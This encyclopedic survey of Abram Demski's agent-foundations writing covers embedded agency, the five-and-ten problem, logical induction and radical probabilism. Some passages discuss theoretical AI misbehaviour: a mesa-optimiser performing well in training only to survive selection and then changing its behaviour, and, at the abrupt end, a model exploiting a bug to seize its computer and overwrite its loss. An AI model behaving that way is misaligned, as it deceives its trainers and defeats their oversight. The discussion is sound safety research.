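# Abram Demski's LessWrong and Alignment Forum writing on agency and uncertainty

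## Agents that are part of the world they reason about

Abram Demski works in agent foundations, research that seeks a precise theory of reasoning, choice and goals as groundwork for making AI safe. For years he did this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Our Team* lists him as a doctoral student at the University of Southern California with an interest in the gaps in formal theories of rationality. MIRI parted with its agent foundations team at the end of June 2024, after Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set it up, grew pessimistic about getting significant results in time (MIRI 2024). Demski continued this research and asked readers to fund it directly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, listed him as independent on its page *Abram Demski* in December 2025, and by November 2026 as a research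 scientist at AFFINE, which runs seminars in alignment theory.

Demski writes on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and on the Alignment Forum, a site from the LessWrong team for technical work on AI alignment. Everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) launched the Forum with the first part of *Embedded Agency*, Demski's best-known work.

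That work disputes the standard picture of a rational agent. Such an agent assigns a utility to every outcome and a probability to every outcome given each action. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over outcomes of probability times utility. It learns by Bayesian updating, which means that after seeing evidence e, it replaces its probability for each hypothesis h with P(h|e) = P(e|h) × P(h) / P(e). Marcus Hutter's AIXI applies both rules with every computable environment as a hypothesis. It gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so simpler environments count for more. It drops the programs that conflict with its observations, considers every possible sequence of actions and responses, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it serves as a definition of ideal behaviour.

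### The player and the game

Demski wrote *Embedded Agency* with Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician then also at MIRI. According to MIRI's page for the work, they first published it in 2018, followed with a lightly rewritten paper in early 2019, and substantially updated every version in August 2020. Much of the new material was Demski's.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) begins with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He interacts with the game only by pressing buttons and watching the screen. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic, and AIXI is one example.

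For Alexei, the world is a function from button presses to results, and he can compare the results of different presses. Emmy lives inside the real world and has no such function. Her action is itself a fact about that world, and since she will take only one, it isn't obvious what it means to compare it with the others. Demski and Garrabrant class this as a problem of decision theory. Emmy is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store an exact model of it, let alone one for each way it might be. They call this the problem of embedded world-models. She can improve herself or build a successor, but she needs some reason to think the result will still serve her goals, which is the problem of robust delegation. She is also made of the same stuff as everything around her, and some of her parts may start to pursue goals of their own. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping those parts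 working toward her goals.

Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that the four difficulties overlap. For example, Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts. A world much larger than Emmy may also contain copies of her, which makes it unclear where her output ends and the rest of the world begins.

### Five dollars or ten

The complaint about choice becomes concrete when someone tries to specify the agent formally. Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If it can inspect its own workings, it may know in advance which it will take. The usual formula for the probability of an outcome given an action divides by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain it won't take the five, that probability is zero, so the formula gives 0/0 and the value of taking the five is undefined. The agent then can't compare the two options.

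An agent that reasons with proofs instead of probabilities can reach a wrong answer, which is worse than reaching none. Suppose the agent is a program A and the universe is a program U, each with access to the other's source code. U returns 10 if A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y", where x and y may be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. Given enough time to search, the agent always returns 5, although one would expect it to find no such proof and return 10.

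The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a suitable formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

1. Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0".
2. Suppose P has a proof. The agent searches long enough to find it, compares 5 with 0, and returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because A does not return 10, and in ordinary logic an "if … then" sentence with a false first part counts as true whatever comes after.
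4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own proof system can carry out steps 2 and 3, since it has both programs to work with, and so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

These steps are all valid, and P is true, but the agent misuses P. It treats P as a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if it took the ten, when P is a conditional that holds only because the agent doesn't take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking longer doesn't help, because a longer search only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

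Demski and Garrabrant consider whether the example works only because the program treats ten as the fallback and takes five when it finds a proof. Their alternative agent looks at short proofs first and takes whichever action the first proof favours. It does well in the simple universe above, because the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs are short too, and they hardly grow when the universe becomes harder to predict. If a convoluted program that provably does the same thing replaces U, the agent again finds the spurious proof first.

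People don't have this problem. Someone who knows they will take the ten might imagine an absurd reason for taking the five ("I'd have to be blind"), but this does no harm because they still take the ten. The formal agent can get stuck taking the five while holding an absurd belief about taking the ten. Demski and Garrabrant take the example as a sign that human choice involves something nobody has yet formalized. They don't expect real machines to fail at picking up money.

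#### Two repairs

The usual reply is that no real agent is certain of its own action, since even a program that knows its source code perfectly may not know the state of the hardware it runs on. This uncertainty removes the division by zero but little else. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the whole spurious argument on the assumption that it does. A well-defined counterfactual may also be a bad one. Consider an agent that nearly always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. When it considers turning right, it infers that it would be malfunctioning and expects whatever else follows from that. So it turns left, and if this is its only reason, it has learned nothing about what lies to the right.

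A better repair is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability, at moments it cannot predict. If it could predict them, it might treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary choices. Over many similar games, the agent gains experience of taking the ten-dollar bill, which it can weigh against any spurious argument.

This works for money on a table but fails when others respond to what kind of agent one is. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a candidate for a job as a security guard, in a world where all agents explore in this way. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can simply read the candidate's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even with no chance of getting caught. A theft caused by random exploration may well benefit the candidate, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or may see no point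 in punishing a one-off anomaly. But a candidate who steals as a settled habit won't get the job. Exploration measures the effect of acting unpredictably, but the candidate needs to know the effect of being predictably a thief.

This kind of problem arises whenever something else in the world resembles the agent or can model it. The standard example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on Demski and Garrabrant's work and describes Bayesian agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what its copy will choose, so it cooperates. This is progress, but it relies on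 evidential decision theory, which ranks an action by how good an outcome the agent should expect given that it takes that action. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes and still recommends defection, so its supporters will not consider the puzzle solved.

### Keeping a secret from Bob

A second kind of counterfactual is about what one might have observed. Demski and Garrabrant introduce it with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High. Alice pays p² dollars whichever card she drew, so she wants p to be small. Bob pays p² if the card is Low and (1 − p)² if it is High, so he does best by stating what he believes. They play once, and Bob is in another room but very good at working out how Alice thinks.

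Alice draws Low. If she shows the card, Bob says 0 and she pays nothing. But Bob knows she would reason this way, so if she had drawn High and kept it hidden, he would have inferred that it was High and said 1, and she would have paid a dollar. An Alice who shows Low cards therefore loses nothing half the time and a dollar the other half, for an expected loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she pays 25 cents whichever card she holds. She would gladly commit to this policy before the draw, but once she sees a Low card, all her incentives are to break the commitment.

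If Alice updates on her card and then maximises expected utility, she will show it, so she can't keep a secret from Bob. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to before making any observations. If Alice follows this theory, she stays silent and loses 25 cents.

Updateless decision theory also handles many other puzzles, including games against copies of the agent. Its weakness is that the earlier self must have foreseen every situation the later self might face. A Bayesian with every possibility already in its prior can do that, but an agent that sometimes thinks of something new cannot, because its earlier self had no view on cases that had never occurred to it. The earlier self must also choose a reaction to every possible observation, which is much harder than choosing a single action.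 With two actions and only ten possible observations, there are already 1,024 plans to compare. The earlier self has to make this harder choice even though it usually knows less than the later self and may reason less well.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Like this decision theory, Bayesian learning generally assumes that the true world is among the hypotheses the agent starts with and has a probability above zero. This assumption is called realizability. Emmy can't meet it in any straightforward way, because she would have to hold inside herself a complete description of her world, which includes a complete description of her.

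Even if all of an agent's hypotheses are false, Bayesian updating still limits how much worse the agent can predict than any one of them. If hypothesis h begins with probability π(h), the agent's probability for any run of evidence is at least π(h) times the probability that h assigns, because the agent averages over all its hypotheses. Taking logarithms shows that the agent's total prediction loss can never exceed that of h by more than log(1/π(h)). A hypothesis that starts at 1 in 1,024 can therefore outperform the agent by at most ten bits in total, however long they keep predicting. The hypotheses can be thought of as experts, with updating shifting trust towards those that have predicted well.

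The agent loses nearly everything else one would want from beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant write that its probabilities may swing back and forth forever or fail to match actual frequencies, and that its estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure may all be badly off. For example, suppose a fair coin is tossed repeatedly and the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and that it lands heads one-third of the time, each with probability one half at the start. Every head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis and every tail halves them. The odds never settle, and the agent becomes almost certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, without end. While it is confident in the first, it expects heads two times in three but sees them about half the time. Although both hypotheses are wrong, the agent's predictions are still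 nearly as good as those of the better one.

AIXI predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, whether or not the world is computable. But the known results about its *actions* assume realizability. AIXI earns the highest expected reward if the environment is drawn from its own prior, which is close to restating its definition. A variant with somewhat randomised actions becomes optimal in the long run if the environment behaves like some program with access to random bits.

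Physics uses idealisations such as frictionless planes, and Demski and Garrabrant accept that a good theory need not be something anyone can run. They object that AIXI gets its results by being much bigger than the world it has to learn about, which a theory of Emmy cannot assume. Emmy has to find approximate versions of what AIXI does, and she also has to solve problems that never come up for AIXI.

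Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment theorist, is blunter than they are about how far the assumption holds in practice. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Sydney, Kosoy said that, outside toy problems, almost every real-world phenomenon is beyond the learning algorithm's effective hypotheses.

The problem is worse in games, where the assumption can be inconsistent. If two players each try to predict the other by running the other's program, they loop forever. If two rock-paper-scissors players can each out-predict the other, they are in a version of the liar paradox. The best-known solution is the reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that themselves consult it, and it answers at random wherever a definite answer would lead to contradiction. Agents with such an oracle can include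 the truth about each other among the possibilities they consider.

Hutter has since taken up the criticism of AIXI himself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the most direct fix, an AIXI that treats its own actions as data from the same source as its observations. People had generally presumed, without proof, that this would fail, and the paper proves that it can. In a world where each observation copies the agent's last action, there is a sequence of actions on which the agent never fully learns the rule. But an adversary picks that sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would produce it on its own. They also proved that a normalised version of the same agent learns any deterministic environment, so the failure is narrower than people had presumed.

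Wyeth and Hutter think better of reflective oracles, which they consider an excellent and perhaps underappreciated route to embeddedness. Meulemans and colleagues use them to get agents whose hypotheses include every computable universe and also the universe they are actually in. This answers the self-reference part of the problem but not the part about size, since these agents still have unlimited computing power. They know everything that follows from their beliefs, whereas a limited agent has logical uncertainty, which is doubt about what follows from its own beliefs.

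### Successors and parts

A limited agent has good reason to delegate work to something more capable, whether a tool, a successor or its own later self. Robust delegation is hard because the agent can't check the work in detail; if it could, it would hardly need the help. It also may not be able to specify exactly what it wants, so it has to give its successor a proxy. The proxy is subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises for it. Demski and Garrabrant, following David Manheim and Garrabrant, distinguish four forms. In the regressional form, the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for lucky noise. Basketball players chosen by height alone, for example, will on average be less skilled than their height suggests. In the extremal form, strong optimisation reaches unusual cases where the old correlation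 no longer holds. In the causal form, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. In the adversarial form, another agent deliberately games the measure. Bayesian estimates correct the regressional form in principle, but they often take too much computation and are reliable only under realizability. The other three forms tend to appear only as optimisation gets stronger, so a test with weak optimisation may not reveal them.

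Searching for a solution to a problem can itself produce an adversary. When people don't know how to solve a problem, they often search a large space of programs for one that does well, as machine learning does, and a rich enough space contains programs that are themselves optimisers. Demski and Garrabrant call the search the base optimiser and such a program a mesa-optimiser, a term also used in a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Their example is evolution, which selects for reproduction but produced humans, who want many other things and sometimes use contraception to get them. A mesa-optimiser that understood its situation might score well in training only to survive the selection, then change its behaviour afterwards. Testing is a weak defence against this. Suppose a program need only print 1 forever, but a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs of a given length print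 1 for a very long time and then print 0. The time needed to rule them all out by observation grows faster than any computable function of the program's length, and even the average over all programs of that length has no computable bound.

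## Uncertainty about logic and the limits of Bayesian updating

Someone can have a program's complete source code and still not know what it will print. The output follows from the code, so finding it takes thought rather than observation. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use a digit of π to show that ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The laws of probability say that when A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. So if φ is true, a Bayesian who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of φ, even before computing the digit.

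The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that an agent that breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent considers fair but that together guarantee it a loss. But a bookmaker who has worked out just one digit of π can run a Dutch book against an agent that hasn't, so an agent would have to know every logical truth to be safe from every bookmaker.

No program, however slow, can compute the ideal probabilities for a consistent theory rich enough to describe computer programs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The ideal probabilities are 1 for every provable sentence and 0 for every refutable one, so a program that computed them could be used to build a sorter that always outputs yes or no, with yes for every provable sentence and no for every refutable one. Suppose such a sorter, S, exists, and let D be a sentence that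 means "S outputs no when given D". If S outputs no, tracing its calculation gives a proof of D, so S should have output yes. If S outputs yes, tracing its calculation refutes D, so S should have output no.

### A troll who tells only the truth

Human mathematicians work with beliefs that are only partly consistent and revise them as they see new proofs. Demski hoped to model this with a computable probability distribution that obeys a weaker logic and is updated by Bayes' rule on each new proof. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) proved that someone who chooses which proofs to reveal can raise and lower the model's probabilities at will. Demski later illustrated the argument by hand for an AI safety reading group and published the drawings as *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018).

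Suppose the mathematician gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each and judges them independent. The four combinations of true and false then have a probability of 1/4 each. The troll reveals a proof that A implies B, which rules out the combination where A is true and B is false. A is true in one of the three that remain, so its probability falls to 1/3, and its odds go from 1:1 to 1:2. The troll then repeats this with a new sentence that the mathematician thinks has an even chance of being true if A is true. The odds halve again, to 1:4, and A's probability falls to 1/5. A third proof lowers it to 1/9. Proofs of the form "not A implies B" raise A's probability instead. Three of them bring it back to 1/2, and a fourth raises it to 2/3.

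The troll never lies, and it can always find another sentence to use. It picks a provable sentence B but doesn't reveal B's proof. Any sentence implies a provable one, so "A implies B" and "not A implies B" both have proofs. The troll only needs a provable B to which the mathematician assigns a probability of at most 1/2 given A. Such a sentence always exists, because otherwise every provable sentence would have a probability above 1/2 given A, and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2. The mathematician's computable beliefs would then separate provable sentences from refutable ones, which no program can do.

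By alternating the two kinds of proof, the troll can make the probabilities of some sentences swing forever between values as close to 0 and 1 as it likes. It can also make a sentence look nearly impossible shortly before someone proves it. Something similar happens to people, who may believe the axiom of choice less after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Demski worried less about hostile outsiders than about mathematicians who troll themselves through the order in which they look for proofs. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, from June 2016, Demski called the original model of bounded rationality "highly questionable".

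One objection raised in a discussion at MIRI was that the mathematician ignores where the proofs come from. If a friend pulls only blue balls from a ball pit, the right conclusion depends on whether the friend is picking at random or choosing them deliberately. Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician at MIRI, found a remedy along these lines, which Demski published in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018).

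Eisenstat starts with a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence some positive probability. The mathematician imagines drawing sentences from μ one after another and throwing out any that contradict the earlier ones by truth-table logic alone. A sentence's probability is the chance that it turns up somewhere in this sequence. When the fifth proof arrives, the mathematician updates on the fact that this sentence came fifth, not just on its being true. Until A is settled, either A or its negation could always be the next sentence drawn, so A's probability stays between μ(A) and 1 − μ(not A). If μ gives A and its negation 1/100 each, no troll can push the belief below 0.01 or above 0.99. The beliefs also converge to a limit that depends on which sentences eventually appear but not on their order.

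Since this is still Bayesian updating from a computable prior, the troll doesn't refute Bayesianism about mathematics altogether. But the prior gives most sentences little protection. The values of μ add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a value above any given positive threshold, and the troll can move the probabilities of all the others through almost the full range. The mathematician also never becomes suspicious, because in the model even a long run of slanted proofs counts as random draws.

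### A market in sentences

Logical induction gives up exact Bayesian updating and gains much more in return. Five other researchers wrote "Logical Induction", but the paper uses a framework for assigning probabilities to sentences that Demski published in 2012. Since then, Demski has mainly interpreted the result.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents on day n means a probability of one half that day. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, Dₙ. A trader has a strategy for each day that determines what it buys and sells at that day's prices. The trader is efficient if its strategy for day n can be computed in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

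Let Tᵢ be the trade made on day i, including the cash paid or received. Let W be a "world", an assignment of true or false to every sentence, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value of everything the trader holds after day n if W is correct. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with Dₙ }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. "Consistent" here means only that W passes truth-table logic and makes everything in Dₙ true. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

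Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader has risked about t/2 dollars. After that, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader gains another 50 cents every day. A trader can even profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "φ or ψ" has a proof but neither φ nor ψ does. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, the bundle is worth at least $10 in every world consistent with that proof.

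Orders also have to vary continuously with prices. Otherwise a sentence such as "my price is below 50 cents" would have no stable price. Traders would buy at any price below 50 cents, because the sentence would be true, and sell at 50 cents or more, because it would be false. If orders vary continuously, there is a price in between at which a trader does neither.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by building one. For any single trader, they can set prices so that its trade on day n gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world, which keeps its total gains below a dollar. They then list all the efficient traders, give each a budget that limits its losses, and combine them, with shrinking weights, into one trader. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. The algorithm sets prices that the combined trader can't exploit, so no efficient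 trader can exploit the market.

#### What the market guarantees

Most of the guarantees are proved by showing that some trader could make money if the market lacked the property. Prices converge, for example, because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. In the limit, prices obey the laws of probability, with provable sentences at 1, refutable ones at 0 and the rest in between.

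The results about what happens before the limit are more useful. If a program can quickly write down a list of provable sentences whose proofs grow longer and longer, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof won't appear until long afterwards. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the next one. When no efficient method can predict the answers, prices approach the right frequency, so the claim that some far-off digit of π is a 7 gets a probability of about 10%. A logical inductor also comes to have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, and to trust its later beliefs more than its present ones.

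"Logical Induction" lists seventeen properties that people wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. Its algorithm was designed to have only two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, but ten more followed. This is good evidence that the criterion of being hard to exploit captures something real about reasoning. One of the five properties it does not guarantee is becoming certain of a general law as the law's confirmed instances come to include every case. No computable method whose beliefs become consistent in the limit can have this property. Sawin and Demski had proved a stronger version of this impossibility in 2013.

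The guarantees put few limits on prices on any particular day. No computable function can give, for every provable sentence, a deadline by which its price must be close to $1. If one did, a program could decide whether any sentence is provable by waiting for the deadline and checking the price, and no program can decide that. The algorithm is also too slow to use, since each day it goes through possible belief states one by one until it finds one that works. It cannot choose which questions to spend time on. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that the way it updates is "not very transparent". The algorithm also doesn't clearly help with the five-and-ten problem. The price of every refutable sentence goes to zero, so working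 out what would follow if one were true could again require dividing by zero.

### Changing one's mind without new evidence

In *Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2018), Demski tried to draw practical lessons from logical induction. The title refers to an essay in which Yudkowsky based advice on reasoning on the Bayesian account, then the best available. Demski's main addition was the importance of predicting in advance. In logical induction, traders make money only by betting before the answer is known, whereas Bayes' rule gives a hypothesis the same credit no matter when someone thinks of it.

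This is relevant to the problem of old evidence. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general relativity explained it, and they rightly counted it in the theory's favour. An ideal Bayesian would have had relativity among its hypotheses all along, so the old evidence could not have raised the theory's probability later. Demski left parts of this problem open.

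Demski later felt that few readers had taken the point, and tried again in *Radical Probabilism* (2020), this time through the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Standard Bayesianism, which Jeffrey called dogmatic probabilism, rests on five assumptions:

1. A rational agent can have different beliefs at different times.
2. At any one time, its beliefs obey the laws of probability.
3. Only observations give it reason to change them.
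4. Once it observes something, it gives that thing probability 1.
5. Observing e leaves all probabilities conditional on e as they were.

Together, these assumptions imply Bayesian updating. After observing e, the agent gives e probability 1, so its new probability for h equals its new P(h|e). Under the fifth assumption, this equals its old P(h|e). Under the third, beliefs never change in any other way.

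Demski follows Jeffrey in keeping the first two assumptions and dropping the rest, and instead requires that no Dutch book can be made against the agent's beliefs over time. There is a well-known Dutch book against agents who don't update in the Bayesian way, so this requirement may seem to bring Bayesian updating back. Suppose an agent gives h a probability of 0.8 conditional on e, but would lower it to 0.6 after seeing e. A bookmaker sells the agent a bet for 80 cents that pays $1 if h is true, but is called off and refunded if e is false. If e happens, the bookmaker buys the bet back for 60 cents. The bookmaker also makes a small side bet against e, which guarantees a profit if e doesn't happen.

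But the bookmaker has to know about the drop beforehand. If the agent's probability could just as easily have risen to 0.95, the same bet could lose money. The argument therefore shows only that foreseeable updates should be Bayesian. Without the fourth assumption, it supports only the weaker conclusion that foreseeable updates should leave conditional probabilities unchanged.

In Demski's view, the important updates that nobody can foresee come from thinking. An agent often can't know the result of a long computation until it has run it, and that result may change its mind without any new observation. Demski was amazed that Jeffrey had reached the same view with no interest in logical uncertainty, because he wouldn't have seen the point of it without that interest.

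#### The cloth by candlelight

Jeffrey himself was concerned with observations that fall short of certainty, such as a glimpse of cloth by candlelight. Suppose the glimpse raises a merchant's probability that the cloth is green from 0.3 to 0.7. The merchant thinks the cloth has a 0.4 chance of selling if it is green and 0.8 if it isn't, and the glimpse doesn't change these two figures. The probability of a sale therefore falls from 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.68 to 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52. This is a Jeffrey update. It would have been an ordinary Bayesian update if the glimpse had made the merchant certain whether the cloth was green.

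A drawback of Jeffrey updates is that their order matters. In an example from *Radical Probabilism*, A and B both start at 50% and are somewhat correlated. Raising B to 60% and then A to 60% leaves B at about 61.5%, while the reverse order leaves A at about 61.5% instead. Jeffrey and the computer scientist Judea Pearl preferred to specify how strongly the evidence supports a belief rather than the belief's final probability. This approach, called virtual evidence, multiplies the odds by a factor, so the order of updates doesn't matter. The merchant's odds of green went from 3:7 to 7:3, so the glimpse multiplied them by 49/9, or about 5.4. Someone who had started at even odds would use the same factor and end up at about 84%.

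Virtual evidence is also useful for combining expert opinions. Demski imagines an artefact that ancient aliens may have made. A metallurgist's tests favour a human origin by 4:1, and an anthropologist's reading of its style favours aliens by 2:1. If the two reports are independent, someone who started at 3:1 for a human origin should end at 6:1. Here one person's judgement serves as another's evidence, a theme Demski returned to in *Judgements: Merging Prediction & Evidence* (2025).

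#### What still counts as irrational

By choosing suitable virtual evidence, an agent can justify almost any change of belief, though it can't raise a probability from zero. The remaining constraints apply to its beliefs over time. Its beliefs must eventually settle, or a bookmaker could keep buying bets from the agent when its probability is low and selling them back when it is high. A standard Bayesian's beliefs can fail to settle, as the earlier fair coin example shows. The agent's current belief must also equal the average of what it expects to believe later. Finally, the agent must be calibrated. If things it calls 80% likely happen 90% of the time, a bookmaker who bets on them at 85% will profit in the long run. This isn't strictly a Dutch book, because the bookmaker risks money, but it still counts as exploitation in logical induction.

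These constraints don't require an agent to welcome every change to its beliefs. Demski says a radical probabilist trusts its own thinking but would refuse a psychedelic pill that scrambled its beliefs. When a reader asked how this followed from the axioms, Demski admitted that it didn't, but called it a sensible way to interpret them. This is a gap in the theory, because a theory that lets beliefs change so freely needs some account of which changes to trust.

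In ordinary reasoning, people often make the kind of update Demski means. They lower their confidence because they have been overconfident before, or begin to doubt a theory before they have a better one. Yudkowsky, a prominent defender of Bayesian reasoning, describes giving a claim odds of a quadrillion to one against, then seeing evidence that favors it by a billion to one. Bayes' rule would leave the odds at a million to one against, but Yudkowsky would conclude that the original odds were a mistake.

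### The Bayesian's reply

Jeffrey held that no observation is certain, because the eye, the optic nerve and the brain all add noise. One reader replied that an artificial agent can at least be certain that its inference algorithm received a particular message. It can then compare how likely that message would be if the cloth were green and if it were not, allowing for faulty cameras and wires, and update as usual. This handles the candlelit cloth without a new rule, and Demski concedes that Jeffrey never showed how to do without such a boundary between agent and world. But the agent would need a model of everything that could go wrong with its hardware, which brings back the assumption of realizability. Demski also thinks the burden is on the Bayesian to show that a rational agent must work this way.

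Engineers object that whoever builds an agent has to give it some rule for updating, and that since a rule is predictable, it should be Bayesian by the Dutch book argument. Demski answers that a rule can be fixed even if the agent can't foresee its results.

The Bayesian can also blame failures of convergence on bad priors. If the agent's hypotheses include every possible bias of the coin, the fair coin is no longer a problem. Demski then offers a coin that lands heads 5 times, tails 25 times, heads 125 times and so on, and the Bayesian adds more hypotheses. Demski isn't sure which side would win if this continued. Updating on the order in which facts arrive, as Eisenstat's mathematician does, avoids the problem, but Demski suspects that every such solution will be either uncomputable or "really dumb".

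Another reader used the betting argument against Demski, objecting that if any computable bookmaker may play, a much larger one could work out how a non-Bayesian agent thinks and take its money. Demski replied that the setting determines which bookmakers count. In logical induction, only bookmakers with efficient strategies count. Where logical uncertainty plays no part, the bookmaker may know the agent's present beliefs but not its future ones or the outcome, and must be sure of a profit. Demski conceded that the convergence argument above then fails, and pointed to a different proof by the statistician Sandy Zabell, but had not worked through its details.

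So a logical inductor is safe only from bookmakers with limited computing power. But a more powerful bookmaker could also exploit any finite Bayesian, just by knowing one more digit of π than the Bayesian does. The objection favours Bayesian updating only for agents that already know every logical truth.

Bayesianism's main practical advantage is its working tools. *Radical Probabilism* begins by listing what a finished alternative would provide, including a new information theory and some counterpart to Bayesian networks, the diagrams that make large probability distributions manageable. Demski had none of these, and advised readers to keep most of their Bayesian habits.

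## Partial agency: learners that optimise through only some channels

A merchant who believes a cloth is green when it is blue can remove the error by changing the belief or by dyeing the cloth. People nearly always change the belief, and so do the prediction systems they build. In *Partial Agency* (2019), the first post of a sequence with the same title, Demski asked why. It is easy to see how evolution, markets or machine learning could push something towards the maximum of a function, but harder to see how they could produce something that uses one channel of influence and ignores another, since a rival that used both should do better.

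Demski calls this partial agency and lists three other names for it used at MIRI. Evan Hubinger calls it myopia, because a myopic system gives the best answer to the present question without regard to later ones. Garrabrant calls it stop-gradients. Training adjusts a neural network along the gradient, the direction that most improves its score, and a stop-gradient makes the training procedure treat some quantity as fixed even though the network affects it. Game theorists do something similar when they look for a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is the best reply to the others' strategies, treated as fixed. In the game of chicken, a driver whom the others can predict would gain by going straight more often than in the equilibrium, because the others would learn to swerve. Demski's own term is directionality, which fits the merchant example best.

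Demski finds partial agency in many places. An agent using causal decision theory ignores what its choice reveals to those who can predict it. Once Alice has seen that her card is low, she ignores how a policy of showing low cards would have hurt her had she drawn a high one. An AI that leaves its off button alone also passes up a way to achieve its goals.

### Why a predictor might leave its data alone

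Demski's main case is supervised learning, in which a network learns to give the correct answers to a series of questions. Suppose a slightly worse answer to one question would change the next question and make it much easier. Manipulation would then reduce the total error, but Demski argues that training works against it:

1. After the first question, training compares the answer with the correct one. The manipulative answer was slightly worse, so training weakens the parts of the network that produced it.
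2. After the second question, training strengthens the parts that gave the easy answer. It does nothing in particular for the parts that made the question easy.
3. Other parts of the network can give the easy answer too. They share the reward without having paid for it, and Demski compares them to parasites.
4. Over many rounds the manipulative parts lose ground, until they no longer have enough influence to manipulate anything.

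The argument fails if the same parts of the network both manipulate the question and benefit from doing so, but Demski considers that situation fragile. The argument also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which deliberately credits earlier actions for later rewards.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested a simpler explanation in the comments. Training treats each question as an independent sample, so it can't represent the effect of one answer on the next question. Demski agreed at first, then decided that independence wasn't the reason. Solomonoff induction, the Bayesian predictor inside AIXI, doesn't assume independence and still doesn't favour manipulators. It scores each hypothesis only on its predictions, regardless of its influence on events, so a parasite gains on the manipulator in the same way. Another reader argued that evolutionary algorithms would favour manipulators,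 but withdrew the argument when Demski pointed out that the rest of the population would get the same benefit.

#### Tampering with the score

Wei Dai raised a harder objection. The argument covers manipulation of later questions, but a model could also manipulate the present one. Training might produce a mesa-optimiser whose goal is a low value in the memory location where the computer stores its loss, the number that measures its error. Such a model would answer many kinds of questions well, since that is usually the easiest way to lower the number. Once it understood its situation well enough, it might output a string that exploits a bug to take over the computer and overwrite the number.

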